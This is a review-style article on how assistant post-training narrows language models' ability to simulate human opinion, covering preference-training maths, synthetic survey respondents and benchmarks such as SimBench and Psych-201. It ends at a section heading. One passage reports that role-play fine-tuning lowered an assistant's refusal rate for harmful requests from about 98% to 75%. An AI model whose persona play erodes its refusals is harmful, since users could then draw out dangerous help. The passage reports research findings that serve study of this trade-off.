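# Simulating people and being a safe assistant: can one language model do both?

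## What assistant training does to a model of human text

Large language models, which generate text word by word, are now used both as assistants and to simulate people. An assistant answers questions, writes code and refuses dangerous requests. For simulation, a researcher might describe a voter and have the model fill in a questionnaire as that person, or a game studio might have it speak a villain's lines. Companies train their models mostly to assist, which makes them worse at simulating people. Training them to simulate people can also make them worse assistants.

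One survey question shows the conflict. Antibiotics do not kill viruses, but when the European Commission asked people across the EU whether they do in its 2013 Eurobarometer poll, 49% said yes, 40% said no and 11% could not answer (The Poultry Site, *Europeans Still Poorly Informed about Antibiotics*, 2013). Among those who gave an answer, 55% were wrong.

If someone puts this question to a model with no further instruction, the model answers as an assistant, and the only good answer is no. Suppose the same user then adds a persona prompt, which is text that describes a person and tells the model to answer as that person, in this case an adult living in the EU in 2013. Now no single answer is right. If the user repeats the request a thousand times to build a crowd of synthetic respondents (also called a silicon sample), about 550 of them should say yes. An assistant that gave this false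 answer 550 times in a thousand would be dangerous, but a health ministry planning an information campaign would have no use for a simulated public that never gave it. The share of simulated respondents who should say yes also depends on the year being simulated, whereas the assistant should answer no in any year. According to ECDC, the EU's disease-control agency, the share of correct answers rose from 36% in 2009 to 43% in 2016, and it was about half in a later European Commission survey.

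*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a misconception held by half of people to explain why developers do not stop at imitating human text. Developers want a model to contain the knowledge that half of people believe the misconception, but they do not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers about it.

### From predicting text to assisting

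Every language model assistant starts out as a text predictor. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans, and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the word that comes next. The result is called a base model. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, because its training text includes exam papers.

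Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of personas, a persona being any character that a text expresses. Behind each line of dialogue stood a speaker with some set of beliefs, moods and aims, which they write as z. The training text does not label z. It contains only the context c and the next utterance u, so what people say next follows

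p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

A model of human text picks a speaker who fits the context so far, then picks something that speaker would say. When the context reveals little about the speaker, many speakers remain possible and the answers vary more. As Kang and colleagues point out, a few demographic traits reveal very little, because a description such as "woman, 45, rural, votes Conservative" fits many people who differ in other ways.

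The argument that this mixture resembles the real public depends on the training text being representative, an assumption Kang and colleagues state openly. The text probably isn't representative on the antibiotics question. Health agencies and doctors write much of the web's material on the subject, and people who believe that penicillin cures a cold seldom publish on it. So a base model isn't guaranteed to produce a 55 to 45 split either.

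Post-training is everything that developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training follows, in which it learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly is called safety training. According to Kang and colleagues, one strong aim of post-training is consistency, which means giving similar answers to the same prompt in one recognisable voice. In their formula, the personality in z then hardly depends on the context c, and the model is somewhat less able to become whoever the context implies.

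### The two objectives

Pretraining maximises the likelihood of human text, measured as the average of log p(u | c) over what people wrote. This objective penalises a model whose predictions are more lopsided than people's answers. On a question where people split 55 to 45, a model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.69, and one that assigns 90 to 10 has a loss of 1.09, whichever answer is true.

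Preference training works differently. In the standard recipe, which Rafailov and colleagues set out, labellers see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer y a score r(y), on the assumption that the labellers' choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Finally, developers train the language model to maximise

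average r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p_ref is the reference model, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

The penalty matters a great deal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that reward alone drives a model to put all its probability on the single best-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper of that title, likewise locates the pressure in the maximising of expected reward, which the penalty merely opposes. With the penalty in place, the best possible model is

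p(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating. The reference model supplies the prior belief, and the reward plays the part of evidence. Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, skips the separate reward model but aims at the same optimum.

### A worked example

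For any two answers Z cancels, leaving a simple rule about odds:

p(A)/p(B) = p_ref(A)/p_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by exp(2), or about 7.4.

| Split in the reference model | Answer that training rewards | Split afterwards | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | the 55% answer | 90/10 | 35 |
| 55/45 | the 45% answer | 14/86 | 41 |
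| 95/5 | the 95% answer | 99/1 | 4 |

The top row shows narrowing, in which the model gives one answer far more often than people do. This could happen on a matter of taste if labellers slightly prefer the more common answer. The middle row shows the antibiotics question, where only a minority of people hold the correct answer but labellers reward it. Most of the simulated public now gets the answer right. This is normative shift, in which a model's answers move from what people do towards what people approve of or what is correct. The term draws on a distinction in the behavioural sciences between normative theories, which concern how people should act, and descriptive theories, which concern how they do act. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) apply this distinction to language models in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. *A Theory of Response Sampling in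 LLMs* (2024) reports the same tendency, with models' answers shifting from the statistically likely value towards an ideal one.

The consensus in the bottom row hardly moves. This fits the results of Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), who found in *SIMBENCH* that, across many datasets, post-training helps on questions where people agree and hurts on questions where they disagree. But a consensus stays this stable only if training rewards it. If labellers had preferred the 5% answer, its share would have risen to 28%.

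The numbers depend heavily on β. If β were halved to 0.25, training would turn the top row's 55/45 split into about 98/2. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress that differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They also point out that two answers with equal reward keep their ratio from the reference model, however small β is, so a good answer that was rare before training stays rare relative to an equally good common one.

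The example is much simpler than real training, which seldom reaches the optimum. Real answers are also long texts, and supervised fine-tuning has already changed the reference model before the formula applies. Labellers often disagree too. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two well-known projects, so a single reward only partly represents labellers' preferences. Labellers also reward qualities other than truth and decency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, describes a typicality bias, a preference for familiar-sounding text, which would push a model towards stock answers even on questions with no correct answer.

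The most important omission is the prompt. In the full formula, the reward is r(x, y), where x is the prompt, so developers can reward "no" when a user asks the assistant and a faithful spread of answers when a persona prompt comes first. In principle, preference training therefore need not damage simulation. It does so if labellers reward the correct answer under both prompts, or if what the model learns under one prompt carries over to the other.

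### Mass-covering and mode-seeking

A common explanation of narrowing, which Hu and colleagues adopt, is the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining minimises KL(human ‖ model), which becomes very large when people say things to which the model assigns almost no probability. This objective is called mass-covering because it pushes the model to leave some probability on everything people say. Preference training amounts to minimising KL(model ‖ target), where the target is the optimum given above. This divergence penalises the model much more for putting probability outside the target than for missing part of it. A model that cannot fit the whole target therefore tends to settle on one of its peaks, which is why this direction is called mode-seeking.

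GX-Chen and colleagues think this explanation needs correcting, and the worked example suggests they are right. With only two answers, a model can reproduce any split exactly, so the 55/45 split becomes the target of 90/10 whichever direction of the divergence is used. They show that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, either direction tends to define a target concentrated in one high-reward region. Better optimisation would not help, because it would bring the model closer to a target that is itself too narrow.

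### How much of the damage comes from post-training

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured narrowing after each stage of training. They told models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as 70% A and 30% B, and made 200 separate calls. They then computed the total variation distance between the stated and actual frequencies, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The 35 points in the top row of the table would be 0.35. For OLMo-2, an open model family whose developers released models from every training stage, the average distance was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

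Further training alone does not seem to raise the error. A version of the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions of extra words of non-instruction text, much of it code, had a slightly lower error than the original (0.168 against 0.203), whereas the assistant version's error was 0.540. Reward is not the whole cause either, since the error also rose in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. The evidence on this point conflicts somewhat. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, a paper from November 2026, cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. But Liu counted distinct meanings in free-text answers, and a model can produce several meanings in the wrong proportions. Part of Liu's evidence also comes from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where an assistant should give only one meaning.

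Base models also sampled poorly, and failed both of the harder five-option tasks in every model family that Jang and colleagues compared. Post-training had not erased the models' knowledge of the distributions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an average error of 0.52 when it produced one choice per call and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single answer.

Some failures may have little to do with assistant training. For example, a model trained on the medical literature may have to simulate a respondent who has never read it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of problem in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, using five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families. They told personas that they had never heard of an obscure product or organisation, then had them rate it alongside an invented one with a similar name. The personas never claimed to know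 the real item when asked directly, but they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale. The invented names may not be perfect matches, and without human ratings for comparison, we can't tell how far off 0.32 is. All five models were assistants, so the test can't show whether assistant training contributes to the effect. But the knowledge comes largely from pretraining, so base models probably have the problem too.

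### What counts as a faithful simulation

Simulation fidelity is how closely a model's answers match what real people or a specified character would say or do. The term covers three different abilities. Hu and colleagues measure how closely the spread of a model's answers matches that of a whole group. Shapira and colleagues measure how well a model predicts individuals, by comparing the probability it gives to a choice with what a particular player then did, over some 10,000 decisions. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, measure how well a model plays characters, partly by the overlap between its replies and reference replies written for the role.

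A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. On the antibiotics question, a model that always says yes predicts 55% of individuals correctly but badly misrepresents the population. A model that says yes at random 55% of the time matches the population perfectly but gets slightly fewer individuals right, about 50.5%. The distinction also affects how to read a result from Jang and colleagues, who put the same survey question to the same persona 50 times and got an identical answer every time in 57% of cases. Such consistency would be unsurprising from one real person, but each of their personas consisted of six demographic traits, a description that fits thousands of people who disagree. A fictional villain has no population to match, so the only test may be whether a reader finds the character believable.

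### Three separate questions

Training an assistant to simulate people can also make it less safe. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an assistant to play 95 different characters, the copies refused an average of 74.78% of harmful requests, down from 98.46% before the fine-tuning. Simulation skill and safety need separate evidence, because a model could be a poor simulator and a safe assistant, or the reverse.

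It is still unclear whether context can keep the two roles separate, so that a persona prompt changes the answers only while it is present. The formula permits this, since the reward can depend on the prompt. The persona selection model, a hypothesis, holds that the assistant is itself one persona that post-training selects from the many in the base model. If so, the others should remain accessible. The early evidence is less encouraging. Shapira and colleagues told assistants to predict what a human would do, instead of asking for a decision directly, and base models still predicted people's choices better.

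## Synthetic survey respondents: the Pew test of 2026

Synthetic respondents have already reached the news. In March 2026 an Axios article cited a statistic that most people trust their doctors and nurses. As the New Statesman (2026) reported, the figure came from Aaru, a billion-dollar New York start-up that questions AI-generated personas instead of people. Real surveys, meanwhile, are getting harder to run. Only 0.5 to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

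In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published a test of whether AI-generated data can duplicate the results of high-quality polls. The test used digital twins, models prompted with a person's profile to answer as that person. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that the synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The synthetic respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

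Assistant training is an obvious possible cause, since narrowing the model's range of answers would make one answer look universal. But thin profiles, old training data, or the order of facts in the prompt can also make a simulated survey go wrong. These problems could affect a base model too.

### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They took descriptions of thousands of people from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 predict how each person voted for president. Across three elections, the predictions and the real votes had a tetrachoric correlation of 0.90 to 0.94, according to an online review, *AI-generated survey data*. This statistic treats each vote as the visible sign of a hidden leaning, and estimates how closely the predicted and real leanings go together. If each candidate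 gets half of the votes, a correlation of r means that the prediction is right in a share

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of cases, which here comes to between 86% and 89%.

A year later, Bisbee and colleagues' *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* raised serious concerns about the quality, reliability and reproducibility of synthetic data. They found that synthetic answers varied far less than those of real ANES respondents, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

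Argyle and colleagues used a base model, the original GPT-3, which had no assistant training, whereas Bisbee and colleagues used ChatGPT. Post-training may not explain the whole difference in results, because the two studies also asked different questions, and a person's vote is unusually easy to predict from the party they support.

### How to make a synthetic respondent

The simplest design is a persona prompt followed by a question. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) gives a typical prompt. It describes a 43-year-old Black man who is an independent, slightly liberal and somewhat interested in politics, and who does not attend church. It then asks how this respondent would assess government spending to help people pay for health insurance, and the model replies with the number of one of three listed options. The researchers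 repeated this for 5,441 profiles, each in a fresh session, and counted the answers.

Their profiles had a weakness unrelated to the model. They drew each trait separately, based on its share in the ANES. This method gets the total for each trait about right but combines traits that rarely occur together. If 12% of people were Black and 40% were Republicans, it would make 4.8% of the sample Black Republicans, regardless of how few there really were.

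Morris and colleagues built a more careful pipeline, called THESEUS, in five steps:

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, so that each profile had the age, sex, race, education, income and location of a real person.
2. They added facts about the person's area, such as its median income and its vote in the 2020 presidential election.
3. Census records contain no political attitudes, so they fitted regression models to about 15,000 interviews and used them to fill in each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits.
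4. They gave each profile to GPT-5.4 and asked for the probability of every possible answer to 16 questions. A person might be 65% likely to approve of President Trump, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely not to know.
5. They weighted the profiles to match census and survey totals, then averaged the probabilities.

If w_i is the weight of person i and p_i(k) is the probability that this person gives answer k, the estimated share for that answer is

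Σ w_i · p_i(k) / Σ w_i

In one variant they also asked the model directly what share of the population would give each answer, and moved the simulated people's average halfway towards that estimate by adding the same amount to everyone's log-odds. Suppose two people have an 80% and a 40% chance of saying yes, for an average of 60%, while the model's direct estimate is 50%. The adjustment lowers the two chances to about 76% and 34%, which brings the average down to 55%. The adjustment helped, especially on recent events, but it means that part of the result comes from the model's guess about the country rather than from the simulated people.

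### Where the method works

Morris and colleagues published their study with Verasight, which sells surveys of its own panel of human respondents and so has a commercial interest in showing that synthetic respondents fail. Pew also has a stake, though not a commercial one, because it believes that speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion. Still, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest version of the method they could, and they report its successes. The table gives some of the errors, each averaged over the possible answers to the question.

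| Question | Error of THESEUS (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, Democrat or Republican | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. A real poll of 1,000 people misses the true share of a 50% answer by about 1.3 points on average through chance alone. So THESEUS did nearly as well as a real poll on the first two questions and much worse on the others. A bigger sample would have helped little, since going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

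The two good results concern questions whose answers can be predicted almost entirely from party, ideology and past vote. Pollsters have also published thousands of results on Trump's approval, which models can learn from. Outside politics the errors were larger. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put questions to 2,000 real adults and to a matching synthetic sample. The average error over 52 questions was 14.5 points. Researchers from across the polling and market research industry had submitted questions for this test, so Verasight is less likely to have deliberately picked questions the models would get wrong.

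Outdated training data explains some of the failures. The US operation in Venezuela took place after GPT-5.4's training, so the model had no information about it, nor would a base model of the same age. But Morris and colleagues found that giving the model live news, which reports events but not how many people noticed them, did not improve the results overall.

The same team then simulated an election that hadn't happened yet, so the model couldn't have memorized the results. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, they created 1,000 personas for each of 14 states, obtained voting probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, and froze the forecasts five weeks before the vote. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic forecasts and 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. The synthetic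 forecasts correctly predicted the winner in 9 of the 14 states, and the polls did so in 10.

The synthetic forecasts were on average 5.7 points too Republican, and this shared lean accounts for much of their error. The squared total error is the squared average lean plus the squared remaining scatter, so without the lean the synthetic error would have been about 6.0 points. The polls leaned the same way by 3.8 points and would have missed by about 5.1 without that lean. The researchers had calibrated their personas to the 2024 election results, which may have contributed to the personas' lean if voters had since moved towards the Democrats. With only 14 races, the remaining gap between 6.0 and 5.1 could easily be chance. The test therefore gives fairly weak evidence that polls are better than the personas, and no evidence of the reverse.

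More encouraging evidence comes from experiments. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants and asked GPT-4 to estimate how people would respond under the different conditions. QUT, an Australian university, reports that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real results. GPT-4 is an assistant, so assistant training had not destroyed its ability to predict how people react. But a strong correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects were the right size, because the correlation would be perfect even if every predicted effect were twice as large as the real one.

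### Answers that disappear

In Verasight's first test, about 3% of people said they didn't know, but the models almost never gave this answer, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Assistant training could well cause this, because users generally want an answer. With the reward gap and β from the previous section's worked example, training that favours a definite answer would cut a 3% share to about 0.4%, or from 45 people to 6 in a sample of 1,500.

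The shortage of "don't know" answers may also come from how the model picks its answers. An answer that 3% of people give is rarely the most likely one for any profile, so a model that gives only the most likely answer for each profile would almost never answer "don't know", even if its estimates of public opinion were perfect. Asking for probabilities, as THESEUS does, removes this cause. Any shortage that remained would be better evidence that training is a cause.

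Pew's study looked at factual knowledge and how certain respondents said they were, as well as their opinions. The synthetic respondents' excess knowledge is also hard to trace to one stage of training, because pretraining probably contributes to it, as the test by Lee and colleagues suggested. A base model might reproduce more human mistakes or just make different ones.

### Differences between groups

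Pew found that synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, but in THESEUS the differences between parties were too small. Its Republicans were not right-leaning enough and its Democrats were not left-leaning enough, with average errors of 11.7 and 13.8 points respectively. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys and found that the models compressed or exaggerated group differences depending on the topic, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

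The form of the answer could account for some of this. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a model that always gives the most likely answer for each group will report 100% and 0%, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the model instead gives cautious probabilities, such as 52% and 48%, the gap shrinks to 4 points.

An assistant trained to stay neutral on politics might also pull both parties towards the middle. But in THESEUS, the way the researchers filled in the profiles may be enough to explain it. They predicted party and past vote with separate regression models. In a town where half the people are Democrats, half are Republicans and everyone votes for their own party, half of the simulated Democrats would be Trump voters if the pipeline drew party and vote independently. Any sensible model would give such people mixed opinions. This would also explain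 why the model did not understate agreement among Black voters, young people and graduates, a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. Race, age and education came from census records, so the pipeline did not have to guess them.

Ratto also compared the models with a simple rule that assigns every group the whole survey's average answer, and the rule was more accurate. In the example above, it would give both groups 50% and miss each by 10 points. The cautious model would do slightly better, with errors of 8 points, so compression alone can't explain why the models were less accurate. They must also have exaggerated some differences, reversed them, or got the overall level wrong. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because nobody knows the survey's average before running the survey.

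The models in Ratto's study were less accurate for disadvantaged groups, including people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) likewise found that performance fell substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans. This is a problem for supporters who hope the method will reach people that pollsters cannot. Pretraining is a plausible cause, since rare groups supply less of the text that a model learns from. Republicans are not rare, so the Pew result for them needs another explanation. The models may have shifted towards opinions that labellers approve of, but in THESEUS the errors were even larger for Democrats.

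Kennedy and colleagues also gave a model the same facts about each respondent in a different order. This alone could change the estimated opinion of the whole public by ten points or more. Researchers who compare a base model with an assistant should therefore try many orders, or they may mistake an effect of the order for an effect of training.

### Richer profiles

Thin profiles do not seem to be the main problem, because models given detailed profiles also predict individuals poorly. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) built twins of real people from their earlier answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people on 164 outcomes in 19 pre-registered studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. That is low, even though people's own inconsistency means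 no twin could reach a correlation of 1. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same kind of model with no personal information, which gives everyone similar answers.

Verasight's results were similar. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns added voting records and each person's view of Trump's tariffs, switched to GPT-5 and had the model reason step by step. The changes improved some estimates and worsened others. In THESEUS, however, step-by-step reasoning lowered the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. The prompt had the model go through the person's party, ideology, voting history and news habits before answering. This suggests that models don't always use the information they already have, and that adding more won't help much until they do.

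Even a synthetic sample with accurate totals may combine opinions wrongly. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared answers from 28 models with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a large US study, on 52 questions about attitudes. It measured how much of the variation in answers follows a single underlying dimension. The more it does, the easier it is to guess someone's other views from their view on one issue. The synthetic answers had a different structure from the real public's. A campaign that used them to find voters with an unusual mix of views would get the wrong answer, even if support for each policy looked right.

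### Socially approved answers

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of, is the error that most resembles normative shift. Chapala and colleagues looked for it with ten ANES questions on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and racial diversity. Human answers to such questions already contain some of this bias, so a model that merely copied the survey would reproduce it, but the concern is that models add more.

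Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, often chose the same socially favourable option for nearly every simulated person. Of the three models, GPT-4.1-mini matched the human answers best overall, but on racial diversity and drug addiction it gave almost the same answer for every simulated person. The larger Llama-3.1-70B fits the pattern less well. On several questions it chose both the most and the least approved options more often than people did, and moderate options less often.

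The researchers set all three models to give their most likely answer every time, which exaggerates any majority. More random settings brought the answers only slightly closer to the human ones, so the models' probabilities were probably already too concentrated on one answer.

Changing the wording helped more. The researchers replaced words such as "good" and "bad" with neutral ones, asked what the respondent would think instead of what "you" think, and where possible asked about a policy instead of a group of people. The answers became more varied and moved closer to the survey results. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Two other prompts backfired and made the answers more uniform. One promised that nobody would judge the answers, a standard technique with human respondents, and the other told the model to value logic and objectivity.

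Chapala and colleagues believe that the bias largely comes from developers' efforts to suppress harmful stereotypes. The success of the new wording supports this, since it suggests that the models still contained more varied opinions than they gave when asked directly. But all three models were assistants, so the test had no base model for comparison. A base model might learn some of the same bias from its training text, because people may publish respectable opinions more readily than embarrassing ones. Meta released base versions of both Llama models, so researchers could put the same ten questions to a base model and to the assistant made from it.

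## SimBench and Psych-201: base models compared with assistants

Two large projects have tested base models and the assistants made from them on the same human data, a comparison the survey studies lacked. Hu and colleagues built SimBench to measure how well models predict how a group of people divides over a question. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, built Psych-201 to measure how well models predict what one person does next in an experiment. The results seem to conflict, since the larger assistants beat their base models on SimBench but the base models win almost every time on Psych-201.

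### How SimBench works

SimBench combines 20 existing datasets of multiple-choice questions. Many of the questions come from opinion surveys such as Afrobarometer, which covers 39 African countries. Others come from experiments in which people chose between two gambling machines, decided whom a self-driving car should kill, or judged whether a program that had produced 63 and 43 was likely to produce 24 next. Visitors to a website rated jokes for one dataset, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, answered factual questions for another. The participants came from more than 130 countries.

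The prompt tells the model that it is a group of people with something in common, such as American Mechanical Turk workers. Hu and colleagues then compare the model's predicted split with the real one, using total variation distance. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives a handy way to read this number, as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two splits to match. The SimBench score shows how much closer the model gets than an even guess, which gives every option the same probability:

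S = 100 · (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even guess))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. On the antibiotics question, where Europeans split 49/40/11 between yes, no and don't know, an even guess has a distance of 0.223. Suppose a model predicts 40% yes, 50% no and 10% don't know. Ten answers in every hundred would have to move, so the distance is 0.10 and the score is about 55. A model that ignores the group and simply gives the correct answer puts 100% on no. Its distance is 0.60 and its score is about −169. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the even guess's average distance across the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero whenever people split evenly.)

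The best of the 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. On average, its predictions put 19 of every 100 answers on the wrong option, compared with 35 for a guess that split answers evenly among the options. Ten models scored below zero.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its score of 40.80 probably understates what newer assistants can do. Within a model family, larger models generally scored higher. Across eight models, scores also correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.46, while OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99. Step-by-step reasoning did help in THESEUS, perhaps because the prompt there specified which facts about the person to consider.

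### Consensus and disagreement

The table gives SimBench scores for some base models and the assistants made from them. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Size | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| OLMo-2 | 32 | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 5.53 | 18.33 |
| OLMo-2 | 13 | 13.83 | 9.59 |
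| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| OLMo-2 | 7 | 2.56 | −21.36 |

A more regular pattern appeared when Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K

Here p_k is the share of people who gave answer k, and K is the number of options. The entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly across the options. It is 0.29 for a question with a 95/5 split and 0.87 for the antibiotics question, including the people who could not answer.

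Across 13 pairs of base models and assistants, the effect of post-training on the score depended on how much people disagreed. Where people nearly agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss beyond that. With two options, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24. Many contested political questions divide people more evenly than this, so post-training lowers scores on the kind of question pollsters most want to ask.

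The correlation between entropy and gain was very strong, at −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, and averaging removes most of the scatter. In Hu and colleagues' regression on individual predictions, the model, dataset and entropy together explained only about 17% of the variation in error. The trade-off therefore appears reliably over hundreds of questions but doesn't predict the result for any single question well.

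The pattern also doesn't prove that base models have learned how people disagree. A model that always guessed 50/50 would be off by 45 points on a 95/5 question but by only 5 points on a 55/45 question. An assistant that predicted 75/25 on the 55/45 question would be off by 20 points, so the model that guessed 50/50 would seem better at simulating a divided public despite having learned nothing about it. Some base models did little better than guessing evenly. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.21 overall, where an even guess scores 0.

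### Splitting the effect of post-training in two

The best simulators on SimBench are all post-trained, which is puzzling if post-training narrows a model's answers. Hu and colleagues tried to explain this by using a mediation analysis to estimate how much of post-training's effect on the score came from lower entropy in the model's predictions.

Two regressions controlled for model family, dataset and how far people disagreed. The first showed that post-training lowered the normalised entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11. The second showed that each full unit of entropy added 15.60 points when post-training was held constant. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives a loss of 1.74 points through lower entropy. The other effects of post-training together added 6.46 points, for an overall gain of 4.72.

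Hu and colleagues think the 6.46-point gain probably comes from better instruction following and a better grasp of the persona. That is plausible, since a base model may not treat "you are a group of people" as an instruction. But the researchers took base models' predictions from the probability of each answer letter, whereas they asked assistants to write percentages. Every assistant in the regressions therefore differed from its base model in how its predictions were obtained as well as in its training, and part of the gain may come from asking for percentages.

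The loss of 1.74 also averages over very different kinds of questions. The regression assigns a unit of entropy the same effect on every question, although a wider spread of answers helps on divisive questions and hurts on questions where most people agree. The loss on divisive questions alone could be much larger.

### Manipulators and conspiracy believers

Even the best models did very badly on some datasets, often worse than guessing that every answer was equally common. One of these datasets contains answers to a test of Machiavellianism, the view that manipulating people is justified if it works. One item is about hiding your real reasons for doing something unless revealing them is useful. Another dataset covers conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the US government knowingly helped cause the attacks of 11 September 2001.

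Hu and colleagues suggest that training models against harmful content may prevent them from expressing harmful views. An assistant that learned to reject a conspiracy theory when a user brings it up could easily underestimate how many people believe it.

The evidence for this is fairly weak, though. The breakdown by dataset covers only the top five models, all of them assistants, so it can't show whether their base models did any better. The same models also failed on the joke ratings, where safety training is a less obvious cause. And GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a test of right-wing authoritarianism, one of the better results in the benchmark, even though assistants don't generally learn to approve of those views. The sample is another possible cause, because the Machiavellianism data come from volunteers who took the test on a personality-test website, and they may differ from the public described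 in a model's training data.

### How Psych-201 works

Psych-201 contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Researchers from many institutions contributed the data and turned each participant's session into a plain-text transcript with the instructions and everything the participant saw and did.

In one experiment, people saw compound words and pressed E if the word existed in English or R if it didn't. The participant in the published example correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" but also pressed R for "seaplane", which is a real word. A good assistant would press E for "seaplane", but a good model of this participant should assign R a reasonable probability, especially if the person has already pressed R for other real words.

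Binz and colleagues gave models the transcripts and recorded the probability that each model assigned to what the participant did next. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, −ln p, averaged over responses. If a model assigned a 30% probability to R answering "seaplane", its loss on that response is 1.20. At 5%, the loss is 3.00. Pretraining minimises the same quantity, which gives base models some advantage. It is still a reasonable measure of simulation, because a model can do well only if the probabilities it assigns to mistakes are close to how often people make them.

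### Base models win

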